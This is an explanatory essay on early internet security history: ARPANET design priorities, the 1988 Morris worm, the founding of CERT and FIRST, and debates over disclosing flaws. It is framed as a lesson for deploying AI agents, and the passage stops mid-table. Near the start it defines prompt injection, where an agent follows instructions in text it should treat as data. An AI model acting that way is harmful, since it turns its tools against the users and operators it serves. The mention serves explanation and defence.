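# How institutions formed around early internet insecurity, and what they teach about deploying AI agents

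## What risks did the early internet's builders accept?

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a network that the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) started in 1969 to link the universities whose research it funded. Vinton Cerf, who designed the internet's core protocols with Robert Kahn, recalled the motive in a 2023 conversation, Freshfields' *Turing with Vint and Whit*. About a dozen universities wanted a new computer every year, which the department could not afford, so it built a network and told them to share. Over the next quarter of a century the network grew into public infrastructure, with security weaknesses that engineers had described in print before the public began using it. Incident response teams, agreed ways of reporting flaws, and firewalls came later.

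An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Companies now deploy agents with known weaknesses, such as prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it should only treat as data. The early internet is therefore a precedent worth checking.

A host is a computer attached to a network. Hosts exchange packets, short blocks of data that carry the addresses of sender and destination, and machines called gateways pass the packets from one network to the next. A protocol is a set of rules for such an exchange. The internet's two main protocols are IP and TCP. IP moves single packets without guaranteeing that they arrive. TCP numbers the data so that the receiving host can put it back in order and the sender can resend whatever went missing.

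A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that lets someone make a system do something its owner does not permit. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help.

### A warning in 1973

Engineers on the ARPANET published their designs and complaints in numbered memos called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. In one complaint, RFC 602, *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, Metcalfe (1973) gave three reasons why the network was open to break-ins. First, computer sites were used to physical limits on who could reach a machine, so they had not prepared for strangers logging in remotely, and many people still chose passwords such as their initials or the host's name spelled backwards. Second, anyone with the phone number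 of a machine called a TIP could dial into the network without identifying themselves, and those numbers had circulated. Third, people still enjoyed the challenge of breaking into systems, although everyone knew how easy it was.

Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, reported that people "who knew what they were risking" had crashed at least two major hosts in recent weeks. He also reported that two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained the password that gives full control of a third system. Metcalfe suspected that there were more violations than anyone knew of and that the number was growing.

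The memo's complaints are about passwords, open telephone lines and bad habits, not the way packets travel. A reader could have concluded that the sites needed to fix these problems while the designers carried on. The memo's date still matters, because the internet, whose basic design Cerf and Kahn worked out in 1973, did not go into operation until 1 January 1983. By then, people had had nine years to learn that strangers broke into networked machines for fun.

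### Where security stood among the design goals

David Clark of MIT, one of the architects of the protocols, later set down what the designers had wanted. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, put one goal above all others, an effective way of sharing networks that already existed, and ranked seven more beneath it:

1. Communication continues when networks or gateways fail.
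2. The internet supports several types of service.
3. It accommodates many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts.
5. It is cost effective.
6. Attaching a host takes little effort.
7. Someone can account for the resources used.

Clark wrote that ranking the goals differently would have produced an entirely different architecture. He explained that getting messages through came first, and detailed accounts of who used what came last, because those were the military customer's priorities in wartime.

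Security is not on the list. In comments he published with the paper in 2013, Clark wrote that the first goal might count as a special case of security, but that the original text does not even hint that anyone might cause a failure on purpose. He found it hard to reconstruct what he had been thinking at the time. He added that security was an important and unresolved objective by the early 1990s, and that he put it first when he drew up requirements for a future internet around 2008.

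The design's top goals also limited where protection could be added later. To let a conversation survive the loss of a gateway, the design keeps all essential records of it in the hosts at either end, not inside the network. Clark acknowledged that this places more trust in the host. It also makes it hard for gateways to tell whether a conversation is legitimate, because they have no record of it.

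### Logins without a password

By the mid-1980s, one of the more popular implementations of TCP/IP came with 4.2BSD, Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system. Each machine kept a list of other machines that it "trusted", and a user logged in on one of those could run commands on it without a password. The receiving machine decided whether to allow this by checking the sender's address in the packet. In *A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software* (1985), Robert T. Morris of AT&T Bell Laboratories pointed out that the sending machine fills in that address itself, and that neither TCP/IP nor Berkeley's software had any way to discover where a packet really came from. Three years later, Morris released the worm of November 1988.

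In April 1989, Steven Bellovin, also at Bell Laboratories, published a broader analysis, *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*. It described flaws that exist "regardless of the correctness of any implementations", so a programmer who followed the protocols perfectly would still reproduce them. Some came from using a sender's address as proof of identity. Others came from routing, the process by which gateways learn which way to send packets. The routing protocols did little or nothing to check who was supplying the information, so a hostile machine could supply false routes.

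Morris's attack was Bellovin's main example of the first group. When two hosts open a TCP connection, each picks a starting number and the other has to acknowledge it. If an impostor forges a trusted machine's address, the reply goes to the real machine, so the impostor never sees the number and should be unable to acknowledge it. But Berkeley's software raised its starting number in fixed steps, so an outsider could work out the next one.

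Bellovin came to the subject through accidents. In *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*, his 2004 reprint of the paper with commentary, he recalled a colleague who plugged a new workstation into the wrong part of the laboratory's network, where it took over the gateway's address. He reasoned that if something could happen by accident, someone could also do it deliberately.

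The commentary also corrects the paper by noting that treating an address as proof of identity was peculiar to Berkeley's software. No official standard had endorsed it, and TCP's designers had never promised that the starting numbers would be hard to guess. Berkeley's programmers built a login system that relied on a property the layer below did not have, and many vendors copied Berkeley until its protocols became standards in practice. The weakness was still there in January 1995, when the incident response team CERT issued a warning. Bellovin (1995), in *More on the new CERT advisory*, explained to confused readers that the attack was the one Morris had described in February 1985.

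### Why protection waited

Slayton and Clarke's *Trusting Infrastructure* (2020) describes the early protocols as serving a small group of researchers who trusted one another and wanted open and free exchange. That explains why nobody pressed for protection, but not why Cerf, who had thought about cryptography in some detail, left it out.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the method, public-key cryptography, in 1976, while Cerf's group was still revising TCP/IP. With older ciphers, both parties need the same secret key, which someone has to deliver beforehand. Public-key methods let two parties who have never met agree on a key over an open line. Since about 1975, Cerf had been working on encrypting packets with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Delivering the keys had been "a nightmare", so he saw at once what the new method could do.

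Cerf gives two reasons for not using public-key cryptography. The first is that he was in a hurry. He had spent five years on the project and needed to get the protocols running on several operating systems and set a deadline for the switch. Stopping to integrate the cryptography would not have helped, he told the South China Morning Post in *The internet was born with two major flaws*. The second is that graduate students did most of the work on the early internet, and he did not expect people busy with exams and theses to look after keys properly. He told Freshfields that waiting seemed reasonable because it was clear that engineers could add the cryptography later.

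These recollections date from decades later and do not fully agree. Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start*, a discussion page from April 2014, quotes Cerf saying that with today's cryptographic technology he "would absolutely have used it". In the South China Morning Post, he doubts, even with hindsight, that building it in would have been a good idea, because the network might have been too difficult to adopt. Perhaps the difference is that modern tools are easier to use. Even so, the first account makes the omission sound like a lack of means, while the second makes it sound like a choice he would repeat.

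Limited computing power was an obstacle to some kinds of protection. In 1989 Bellovin cited a time of 2.3 milliseconds for one encryption with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's published cipher, in software on a machine that ran a million instructions a second. DES works on eight bytes at a time, so such a machine could encrypt at most about 28,000 bits a second. That was plenty for a telephone terminal but about a hundredth of what Xerox's first Ethernet carried in the mid-1970s, so encrypting all traffic required special hardware. Bellovin cited the figure to show that any host could choose an unpredictable starting number for each connection, since doing so takes only one encryption. Slow computers are therefore a much better excuse for the missing encryption than for the predictable numbers.

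### Did the NSA discourage protection?

People still argue about how far secrecy explains the early internet's weak security. According to Diffie, Larry Roberts, who was funding the ARPANET at ARPA, went to the NSA in 1972 to propose work on network security. They disagreed over classification, because Roberts's office did not want to fund secret research and the NSA's representative wanted to do only secret research. Cerf's later work with the agency produced a secure version of the internet that used classified cryptography, and he could not tell his colleagues about it.

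Some people also make the stronger claim that the NSA told DARPA it would take a very poor view of any security mechanism in TCP/IP. One participant in the early protocol work has repeated this claim, but only as something others had said.

The agency's conduct elsewhere makes the claim plausible. In 1977 one of its employees wrote a letter suggesting that publishing cryptography research could break export law, and Hellman took the risk seriously enough to consult Stanford's lawyers. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (Landau, 2015) describes how the agency sought control over the security of private communications from the 1980s to the mid-1990s. It also covers the 1990s fights over exporting cryptography. Export limits alone would have been awkward for a protocol meant to run on every make of computer in every country.

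Landau also dates the start of the NSA's work on securing private communications to the 1960s and 1970s, when the agency is said to have blocked protection for the internet. A Slashdot commenter responded to Cerf's story by pointing out that declining to publish a classified cipher is different from forbidding an open one. An open cipher was available from 1977, when the government adopted DES as a public standard, and Cerf's own programme built a packet encryptor with it. He reports difficulty delivering keys in that work and mentions no order from the NSA. The evidence therefore shows that secrecy narrowed the designers' options. The claim that the NSA went further and warned DARPA off is hearsay, and the internet's lack of protection can be explained without it.

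### Chosen or unforeseen?

An accepted risk is a danger that people know of, or could know of, when they choose to deploy instead of delaying or redesigning. Much of the early internet's record fits this definition. One builder visited the NSA in 1972 to talk about network security, and another spent years on packet encryption before deciding that it could wait, so both had thought of the problem.

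Clark's and Cerf's accounts suggest otherwise. The designers Clark describes planned for gateways to fail, but he found no mention in his own paper of people deliberately making them fail. Cerf saw the network as an experiment and could not imagine it growing as large as it did.

Both can be true, because they concern different dangers. The designers knew that someone might listen in on the line and accepted that risk when they put off encryption. Clark's goals don't cover an attacker who already has a machine on the network, whereas Bellovin's paper assumes that the attacker has more or less complete control of some host on the internet. The designers accepted this second risk only in the weaker sense that they could have known about it, since Metcalfe had told them in 1973 that intruders were already taking over machines.

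The word "accept" fits the people who came later much better. By 1989 anyone who sold or ran Berkeley's software could read what was wrong with address-based logins. Brian Carpenter, then at the physics laboratory CERN, remembers elementary attacks there from about 1986 and the appointment of its first network security person in about 1988. Even so, vendors kept shipping the software and sites kept connecting. Slayton and Clarke give an economic reason, which is that buyers can't easily judge how secure a system is, so producers gain little by spending money on security. In most cases, when a department bought a workstation in 1990 and connected it to the network, the vendor had accepted the risk on the department's behalf.

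Standards writers recorded their own neglect of security. The whole security section of RFC 1060, from 1990, reads "Security issues are not discussed in this memo." *Thou Shalt Discuss Security* (Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) identifies it as the first RFC with such a section. In a mailing-list exchange reproduced in *Security issues are not discussed in this memo* (Denny, 2026), Carpenter recalls that the phrase arrived with RFC 1311 in March 1992, but RFC 1060 had already used it. Neither memo shows neglect by itself, since RFC 1060 is a catalogue of assigned numbers and RFC 1311 introduces a document series. But RFC authors kept using the sentence, "quite liberally" in Carpenter's words.

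In October 1993 the RFC editors introduced a one-sentence rule that made a security section compulsory. Whitaker and colleagues compared 8,437 RFCs and found that security sections became substantially longer and better after the rule, and that authors also wrote more about security in the rest of their memos. Even so, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) described these sections as historically "relatively weak". It gave the detailed advice that the rule lacked, and Whitaker and colleagues measured a further improvement after its publication.

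Diffie, whose invention the designers left out, thinks it "incredibly lucky" that they could not build a secure network, because a network that could keep people out would have kept the startups out. Nobody can test that claim, but Cerf's expectation that security was "retrofittable" came true for web pages, which browsers now fetch over connections secured with public-key cryptography. Bellovin was less hopeful about the protocols underneath, because any repair there has to work with every machine already installed. Slayton and Clarke write that when trust within the research community broke down in the late 1980s, the old standards were embedded in too much working infrastructure to revise easily, and people instead set up organisations to keep an insecure network running.

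## How did the 1988 worm lead to incident response teams?

In 1988 the internet connected about 60,000 computers, and no organisation was responsible for securing the whole network. On the evening of 2 November, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that he meant as a harmless experiment. By the next morning it was clogging machines at most of the major research centres in the United States. Less than five weeks later, DARPA announced a team that anyone on the internet could call in an emergency.

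### How the worm got in

The worm attacked Sun-3 workstations and Digital's VAX computers running Berkeley Unix or systems derived from it. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, describes four ways it got in. The mail program sendmail had a debugging feature that let a stranger send it commands to run. The finger service, which answers queries about a machine's users, set aside a fixed amount of memory for each query. A longer query overwrote nearby memory and could make the machine run code hidden in the query. The worm also guessed passwords and used Berkeley Unix's lists of trusted machines.

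Most of these weaknesses were already known. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) report in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that several people had told Berkeley, around the time of 4.2BSD, that sendmail came with the debugging feature switched on. Berkeley's next version still had it on, and so did Sun's. Some sites, including a large computing project at MIT, had turned it off themselves, but this was much harder without the source code. The worm's password guesses started with the user's own name and the surname spelled backwards, and Metcalfe had complained in 1973 about people choosing passwords much like these. Once the worm was running on a machine that others trusted, it could log in to them from there, without the forged addresses described in Morris's 1985 paper.

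The worm destroyed no data, but it overloaded machines with copies of itself. A new copy was supposed to check whether another was already running and, if so, one of the two would quit. The check often failed, and even when it worked, the copy due to quit kept attacking other machines for a while first. Copies accumulated until the machines could do little else, so their managers noticed quickly. Experts told the GAO that a slightly better program could have erased files or stayed hidden for weeks.

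### How many machines?

The usual estimate of 6,000 infected machines is very weak. On the Thursday evening, two MIT computing staff told a Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts and that the worm had infected about 10% of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis, who worked alongside them, call the 10% "a pure guess" that seemed reasonable at the time. Reporters then applied it to all 60,000 hosts to get 6,000.

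The GAO pointed out that other sites did not have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. It found no official count of infected machines, partly because no one was responsible for collecting one. A Harvard researcher who had asked users over the network estimated the total at between 1,000 and 3,000. But Stanford reported in a message that the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines, and mentioned a figure of about 2,500. If the message was right, Stanford alone may have exceeded the low end of that range. Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Incident*, wrote only of "thousands of machines", and the evidence doesn't support a much more precise figure. The Harvard researcher also estimated the cost, at between $100,000 and $10 million.

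### Fixing it by telephone

The people who stopped the worm mostly worked at universities, and many of them already knew one another. Keith Bostic at Berkeley posted the first fix for sendmail at about 6 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday and advised people to rename their compiler, which the worm needed to install itself. Eugene Spafford at Purdue set up a mailing list for everyone working on the problem. Groups at Berkeley and MIT stayed up that night reconstructing the worm's source code. By Friday evening most sites had removed the worm.

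The people fighting the worm lost a lot of time because information was slow to reach those who needed it. At 3:34 on Thursday morning, Andy Sudduth at Harvard anonymously posted a warning with three steps for blocking the worm. It took 26 hours to reach MIT. Many sites had shut down their mail when they learned that the worm came in through sendmail, and the warning sat for most of a day on a relay machine that was probably off the network. Ed Wang at Berkeley worked out the worm's finger attack at around eight that morning and mailed a colleague, who did not read the message until the crisis was over, so other people had to rediscover the attack that evening.

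People who did receive a fix could not tell who had sent it. Sudduth had sent his warning by connecting directly to a mail machine at Brown University and typing in a made-up sender, and the network delivered it like any other message. An attacker could have sent a harmful "patch" in Bostic's name just as easily. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) records that several different fixes were in circulation, with no way to check where they came from or whether they contained malicious code. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had no Unix expert on site, received conflicting advice and struggled to work out which fixes would work and who had written them.

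People relied on knowing each other, but this didn't always work. When the MIT group phoned Berkeley before dawn on Friday to exchange code, the man who answered Bostic's phone suspected a trick. They offered him an MIT number that he could check in the network's directory, but he never called back. Even an authentic fix could be faulty. Bostic's first patch stopped the worm, but the debugging feature could still be switched on by sending an empty command. He corrected this about five hours later.

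Eichin and Rochlis concluded that the "old boy network" had worked well and that nobody could formalise it. By then the internet had an estimated half a million users, most of whom knew nobody at Berkeley or MIT. On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, a branch of the NSA, brought together more than 75 people who had dealt with the worm. No software vendor took part, although vendors would have to write most of the patches. The group's first recommendation was a coordination centre where site managers could report problems and get solutions, and its fourth was to stay on good terms with the old boy network.

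### A centre founded on a handshake

William Scherlis and Stephen Squires at DARPA had spent 72 hours taking calls and coordinating the work at Berkeley and MIT, and they did not want to do it again. Scherlis wrote a memo to DARPA's director proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team", according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988*. In *Account of the 2 November 1988 internet virus*, a memo to the director that also carries Squires's name, Scherlis (1988) argued that the speed and scale of the infection called for more aggressive work on security technology and policy.

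On 14 November Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. They agreed to put the team there. Senior defence officials met the same day to review the outbreak. According to the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), the officials wanted a national centre with staff on duty day and night who could coordinate solutions and confirm where a fix came from. They proposed using the Pittsburgh team as the model.

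DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, on 6 December. Its office in Pittsburgh was the CERT Coordination Center, CERT/CC. In the press release, DARPA (1988) called it a prototype for similar teams serving other groups of computer users. Slayton and Clarke found that its charter rested only on "a handshake agreement" between DARPA and the institute. Richard Pethia, a manager at the institute, was to run it, and by the end of the first week he had found four people to work on it part-time.

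People had a phone number to call 34 days after the worm's outbreak, which was fast, but fifteen years had passed since Metcalfe's memo. The team could start so quickly because it needed no new law or changes to anyone's software, and it had no power over the sites it served. The GAO wrote in June 1989 that CERT "has no authority" and would have to earn enough credibility for people to act on its advice. The auditors did not think such teams were enough, and recommended that a group of federal agencies set security policy for the whole internet.

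### What happened when someone called

The first call came on the night of the announcement, from a federal laboratory on the West Coast. The laboratory had discovered someone breaking into its computers and wanted to know how they were getting in and why. The case took ten days.

Staff worked in shifts so that someone was always watching the phones and e-mail. Mark Zajicek, an electrical engineer who worked for Pethia and had no background in security, answered calls, wrote down the details and passed them to someone with the right technical knowledge. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, saw him doing this, decided she could do it too and joined the team. By mid-1989 the centre had five people and could draw on more than 100 outside specialists. DeHart (1989), announcing the service to Unix users, wrote that it was meant to supplement the informal groups of experts who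 already dealt with emergencies, and in effect CERT/CC let people who didn't know those experts reach them.

CERT/CC also told vendors about flaws that callers had found, and people later complained that it kept flaws secret for too long. It put the sites involved in an attack in touch with each other as well. When two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA's computers, NASA contacted both CERT/CC and the computing centre that ran Denmark's academic network. The Danish centre identified the hackers and caught them with help from CERT/CC and the police. The network set up its own response team in the summer of 1991.

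All this took a lot of work. AusCERT's *Forming an Incident Response Team* (1995), written by the Australian team two years after it started, estimates that one full-time technician can handle one new incident a day while keeping about 20 others open. A team on call around the clock needs at least three such technicians to avoid burnout. According to AusCERT, existing teams had almost nothing in common except underfunding, understaffing and overwork. Three Brisbane universities had founded AusCERT themselves after the Australian government refused to fund it.

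CERT could publicize a patch, but it had no authority to make a vendor write one or a site install it. Two break-ins in November and December 1988 had already shown that either step could fail. Intruders used a flaw in a Unix file-transfer program to enter machines at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation. Berkeley had sent out a patch in October. Mitre's staff had installed it on many machines but not on the one the intruders found. Livermore had patched its Berkeley systems, but the vendor of its other machines had not released a patch. Officials at one large vendor told the GAO that a single repair could require about twelve different patches, and that sending one to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars.

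### From one team to a network

DARPA expected other networks to set up their own teams, and US agencies did so quickly. The Department of Energy began building one at Livermore in February 1989. That summer CERT/CC held the first of a series of workshops on incident response, and 79 people registered.

In October 1989, a worm called WANK, short for Worms Against Nuclear Killers, spread among computers on DECnet, which used Digital's own protocols instead of the internet's. Computer scientists at different sites analyzed it separately and, because of small errors, didn't realize they were all studying the same worm. People had duplicated each other's work in November 1988 too, but this time response teams existed. Each team served its own network, and the teams had no reliable way to share their findings.

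In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed what they called the CERT System. Nine of the eleven were US government agencies, and the only foreign member was the French part of a space-physics network. The name suggested that CERT/CC, in Pittsburgh, was at the center, so in 1992 the group renamed itself the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST. The obstacles to working together were often mundane. FIRST's own history lists language, time zones and differing conventions. The Australians, for example, had to settle with CERT/CC whether 1/8/94 meant 1 August or 8 January. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) noted that none of the three American teams it described had yet faced an emergency on the scale of the 1988 worm.

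To join FIRST, a team needed a nomination from an existing member and the approval of at least two-thirds of the steering committee. It also had to say whom it served, how to reach it, how it operated and whether it could communicate securely. When the US standards institute NIST announced FIRST in March 1993, 21 teams were taking part, five of them European and the rest American. By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members, 42 of them American, 13 European, two Australian, one Israeli and one Mexican. Companies now made up 39% of the membership, more than any other sector. A task force on FIRST's future warned that commercial teams might find it hard to share information because they competed with each other and had promised their customers confidentiality.

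The people who had founded the network did not know the newcomers, so several of its leaders wrote down how a team ought to behave. In RFC 2350, published in June 1998, a group of internet standards writers asked each team to set up a secure way of communicating and to state publicly whom it serves, who gave it its authority and which kinds of incident it handles. In a handbook published the same year, CERT/CC advised new teams that technical experience was desirable in staff, but willingness to follow procedures was far more important.

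Slayton and Clarke see this as a general problem of growth. A few dozen people can rely on knowing each other, but a worldwide field can't, so its members had to trust procedures instead. They add that a written standard is not enough, because it describes how a team should act but gives a stranger no reason to believe that it will, so somebody has to check. In September 2000, European teams set up a service called Trusted Introducer to do this. It listed teams that it recognised as genuine and, for a fee, accredited those that showed they followed good practice. By the end of 2001 it had listed 55 teams and accredited eight. Five years later the figures were 92 and 48.

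The argument is convincing, but the procedures never completely replaced personal relationships. FIRST's nomination rule made a personal recommendation a formal requirement. When European teams began running training courses in 2002, participants asked for more time to get to know each other, so the organisers added a social event on the Friday night. An earlier central office for coordinating Europe's teams closed in 1999, after some teams objected that it was too "top-down" and competed with their own work. Slayton and Clarke rely heavily on interviews with seventeen early leaders in the field, so their study is good evidence of how people built the network, but it cannot show how much damage the network prevented.

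### Worms faster than the teams

The larger network faced an early test on 26 March 1999 from Melissa, a virus that spread around the world faster than any before it. CERT/CC took calls from countries as far apart as Sweden, Qatar and New Zealand, and many teams passed its advisory on to their own users. But when FIRST asked its members how Melissa had affected them, it took almost four days to collect and summarize the answers.

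The next two worms spread far faster. Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, and Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003. The network researcher David Moore and colleagues measured the spread of both.

| Worm | Computers infected | Doubling time | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, November 1988 | 1,000 to 6,000, by guesswork | not measured | within two days of the outbreak |
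| Code Red, July 2001 | about 359,000 | about 37 minutes | one month before |
| Slammer, January 2003 | at least 75,000 | 8.5 seconds in the first minute | six months before |

Code Red had to connect to each target and wait for an answer before sending itself. Slammer fit in a single packet and needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Growing from one infected machine to 75,000 requires a little over 16 doublings. That would take about ten hours at Code Red's doubling time of 37 minutes, and under two and a half minutes at Slammer's 8.5 seconds. Slammer slowed down as it congested the networks, but it still reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In 1988, the best programmers in the country had needed most of a day to find out how the worm used the finger service.

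Response teams could still do useful work after the first ten minutes. They could tell network operators which traffic to block and tell the owners of infected machines how to clean them. Slammer stayed only in a computer's memory, so restarting the machine removed it, though an unpatched machine could be reinfected almost at once. CERT/CC had also warned about the two flaws in advisories published in June 2001 and July 2002, well before anyone released the worms.

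The teams could not prevent the outbreaks, because that depended on thousands of separate owners installing a patch. In 1989 system managers told the GAO that they left patches uninstalled because they looked after the machines only part-time, they feared that an update would bring new errors, and updates could be expensive without a maintenance contract. Some sites did not know who their system managers were. With Slammer, another reason was that many people running Microsoft's database did not know they had it, because it also came built into other companies' products.

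## How did reporting security flaws become an accepted practice?

A vendor can't patch a flaw it doesn't know about, so whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell. In the 1980s, the respectable choices were the vendor and a small circle of experts.

Telling only the vendor often achieved little. Several people had warned Berkeley about sendmail's debugging feature, but it was still on when the worm used it in 1988. A vendor that repaired a flaw had to pay for the work and then persuade customers to install a patch they did not know they needed. If the vendor did nothing, those customers had no reason to complain. Google's security researchers later also let vendors choose when a flaw became public, for more than a decade. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, recalls that many fixes took over six months and some never came.

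The experts had closed mailing lists. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* describes one from 1989, Zardoz, on which cautious members only hinted at new flaws. Some said the list was useless unless people explained exactly how each flaw worked, while others feared that such explanations would reach intruders. The manager of an ordinary site could not read the list.

### The case for telling everyone

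Bugtraq opened in November 1993 as a mailing list where anyone could read and post the details of security flaws. Publishing those details to everyone, whether or not a patch exists, is called full disclosure. Jeremy Rauch defended the practice in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999). He had a stake in the matter because he had helped found SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq.

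Rauch argued that people who report flaws privately assume they are the first to find them. Attackers often had an exploit for months or years before the vendor heard about the flaw. Exploits also tended to surface while the vendor was still working on a patch, because someone had leaked the details or a second person had found the same flaw. He thought users were better off knowing about an unpatched flaw than being exposed to it unknowingly, since they could at least look for a workaround.

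Supporters also expected publicity to make vendors fix flaws. *Software Vulnerabilities* (Cencini, Yu and Chan, 2005) lists this as one of the two main arguments for full disclosure. Rauch denied that the purpose was to embarrass vendors, but he pointed to a recent case in which someone published an exploit for Microsoft's web server and patches quickly followed.

Later attacks weakened another of his arguments, that open discussion taught programmers to avoid whole classes of mistakes. He said that new exploits for buffer overruns, the error that the 1988 worm used in the finger service, had slowed to a trickle. Code Red and Slammer both exploited buffer overruns within four years of his article, and Cencini and colleagues found that such attacks were still the majority in 2005.

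### The case against

CERT/CC objected to publishing working exploits because, in its experience, few people benefited and many more suffered when others used the exploits maliciously. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, went further in an October 2001 essay. He blamed "information anarchy" for that year's worms and told security researchers to stop supplying the blueprints for them.

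The best evidence for Culp's side came later, from the Slammer worm. In 2002 the researcher David Litchfield demonstrated a flaw in Microsoft's database software at the Black Hat conference, with code that exploited it. According to Duo, he later realised that the worm's author might have used his code as a template, and he began to doubt that publishing sample code was always worthwhile. Microsoft released its patch well before the worm appeared, so keeping the flaw secret until a patch was ready would not have prevented the worm. Withholding the code might have prevented it or only delayed it.

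The dispute over publishing flaws depends on how often attackers find the same flaws as honest researchers and how many attackers can write their own exploits, both of which are hard to measure. If attackers usually find the same flaws, secrecy mainly keeps users from learning about them. If most attackers can only use exploits that somebody else has written, publishing exploits lets more people attack. Both could be true, which would favour publishing a warning without the exploit code. Neither side could settle the dispute by counting, because people who keep a flaw to themselves don't report that they have it.

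### Five days, 45 days, 90 days

To agree on what to do about a flaw, people first had to know they were discussing the same one, but databases and products used different names for it. In 1999 the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that supports the US government, started Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known vulnerability one identifier. An entry held little besides the identifier, a brief description and references to reports elsewhere, so both sides of the dispute could use it.

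In June 2000 a researcher who went by the name Rain Forest Puppy posted RFPolicy to Bugtraq. Vendors had been complaining that researchers published flaws without giving them a chance to respond. Under RFPolicy, a vendor had five working days to reply to a report and then had to keep the researcher informed, but it did not have to finish a patch within those five days. If the vendor stopped communicating, the researcher could publish everything, including exploit code. An honest vendor could comply with little effort, and vendors could no longer use the excuse that nobody had contacted them.

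CERT/CC moved towards the publishers a few months later. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October it would publish every flaw reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It allowed itself exceptions:

- It would publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw or the threat was especially serious.
- It would wait longer if the repair meant changing a standard or a core part of an operating system.
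- It could negotiate a different date with the vendors affected.

CERT/CC still refused to distribute exploits. It said it published unpatched flaws because researchers without a responsible channel felt they had to go public themselves to pressure the vendor into acting, and they often included a working exploit when they did. It rejected a 30-day deadline because 45 days was already tough for a large organisation to meet.

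Microsoft tried to limit what was disclosed. Poulsen (2001), in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan*, reported that Microsoft and five security companies had agreed to leave exploit code and technical details out of their first public warnings and to wait 30 days before releasing a fuller account. Elias Levy, who had moderated Bugtraq, called the group an "information cartel" because its members could still share the details during those 30 days with each other and with clients who signed a confidentiality agreement. Levy worked for SecurityFocus, whose business depended on open information. Even so, sharing secrets among selected companies proved risky. In 2012, exploit code for a serious Windows flaw leaked from a Microsoft programme that gave security companies early warning, and appeared on a Chinese-language forum.

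The group planned to turn its rules into an internet standard. In February 2002 Steven Christey of MITRE and Chris Wysopal of the security company @stake submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards. Under the draft, a vendor would acknowledge a report within seven days, send weekly updates and try to resolve the flaw within 30 days. The vendor could then ask the researcher to hold back the details for up to 30 more days. Wysopal had said he wanted rules as strict for vendors as for researchers. The draft expired after six months without becoming an RFC. That September some vendors formed the Organization for Internet Safety to write their own guidelines, and did not invite researchers or users to join.

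In 2010, Microsoft began calling its preferred approach "coordinated disclosure" instead of "responsible disclosure", which implied that researchers who did otherwise were irresponsible. Coordinated disclosure means telling the software's maker about a flaw first and publishing later, after a period of secrecy called an embargo. An international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, followed in 2014 and covered how vendors should receive reports and announce fixes.

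Google founded Project Zero in 2014 and gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it was made public. Early in 2015, Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's patch was due. Google (2015) softened the policy by allowing up to 14 extra days for vendors that had a patch nearly ready. Of the 1,927 flaws that Project Zero counted under this arrangement by July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 more in the extra fortnight. The other 60 became public without a patch. Apart from these 14-day extensions, Project Zero extended its deadlines in only ten cases. Vendors got 216 days to fix Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processors.

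Project Zero argued that publishing an unpatched flaw rarely helps attackers much. Its reports usually cover only one of several flaws that an attacker must chain together, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could probably have found a different flaw. This is a good answer to CERT/CC's worry about exploits when a target is well protected and takes several flaws to break into, but many products take only one.

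From 2021, if a vendor met the deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install the patch. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) ended both extensions on 13 November 2026. Project Zero now publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not it has been patched. Because AI has made flaws much quicker to find and exploit, the limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, a deadline CERT/CC thought unrealistic in 2000.

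### One flaw under four rules

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a popular web server on day 0. The vendor needs 70 days to release a patch if it starts immediately, but takes 200 if nobody is pressing it. On day 30, a criminal group finds the same flaw and begins using it unnoticed. The timeline is invented, though 200 days is consistent with Project Zero's recollection of fixes that took over six months. "Non-disclosure" here means that the researcher tells only the vendor.

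| Rule | Patch | Public learns of the flaw | Days of attacks on unaware users | Days public without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure | day 200 | day 200, from the patch | 170 | 0 |
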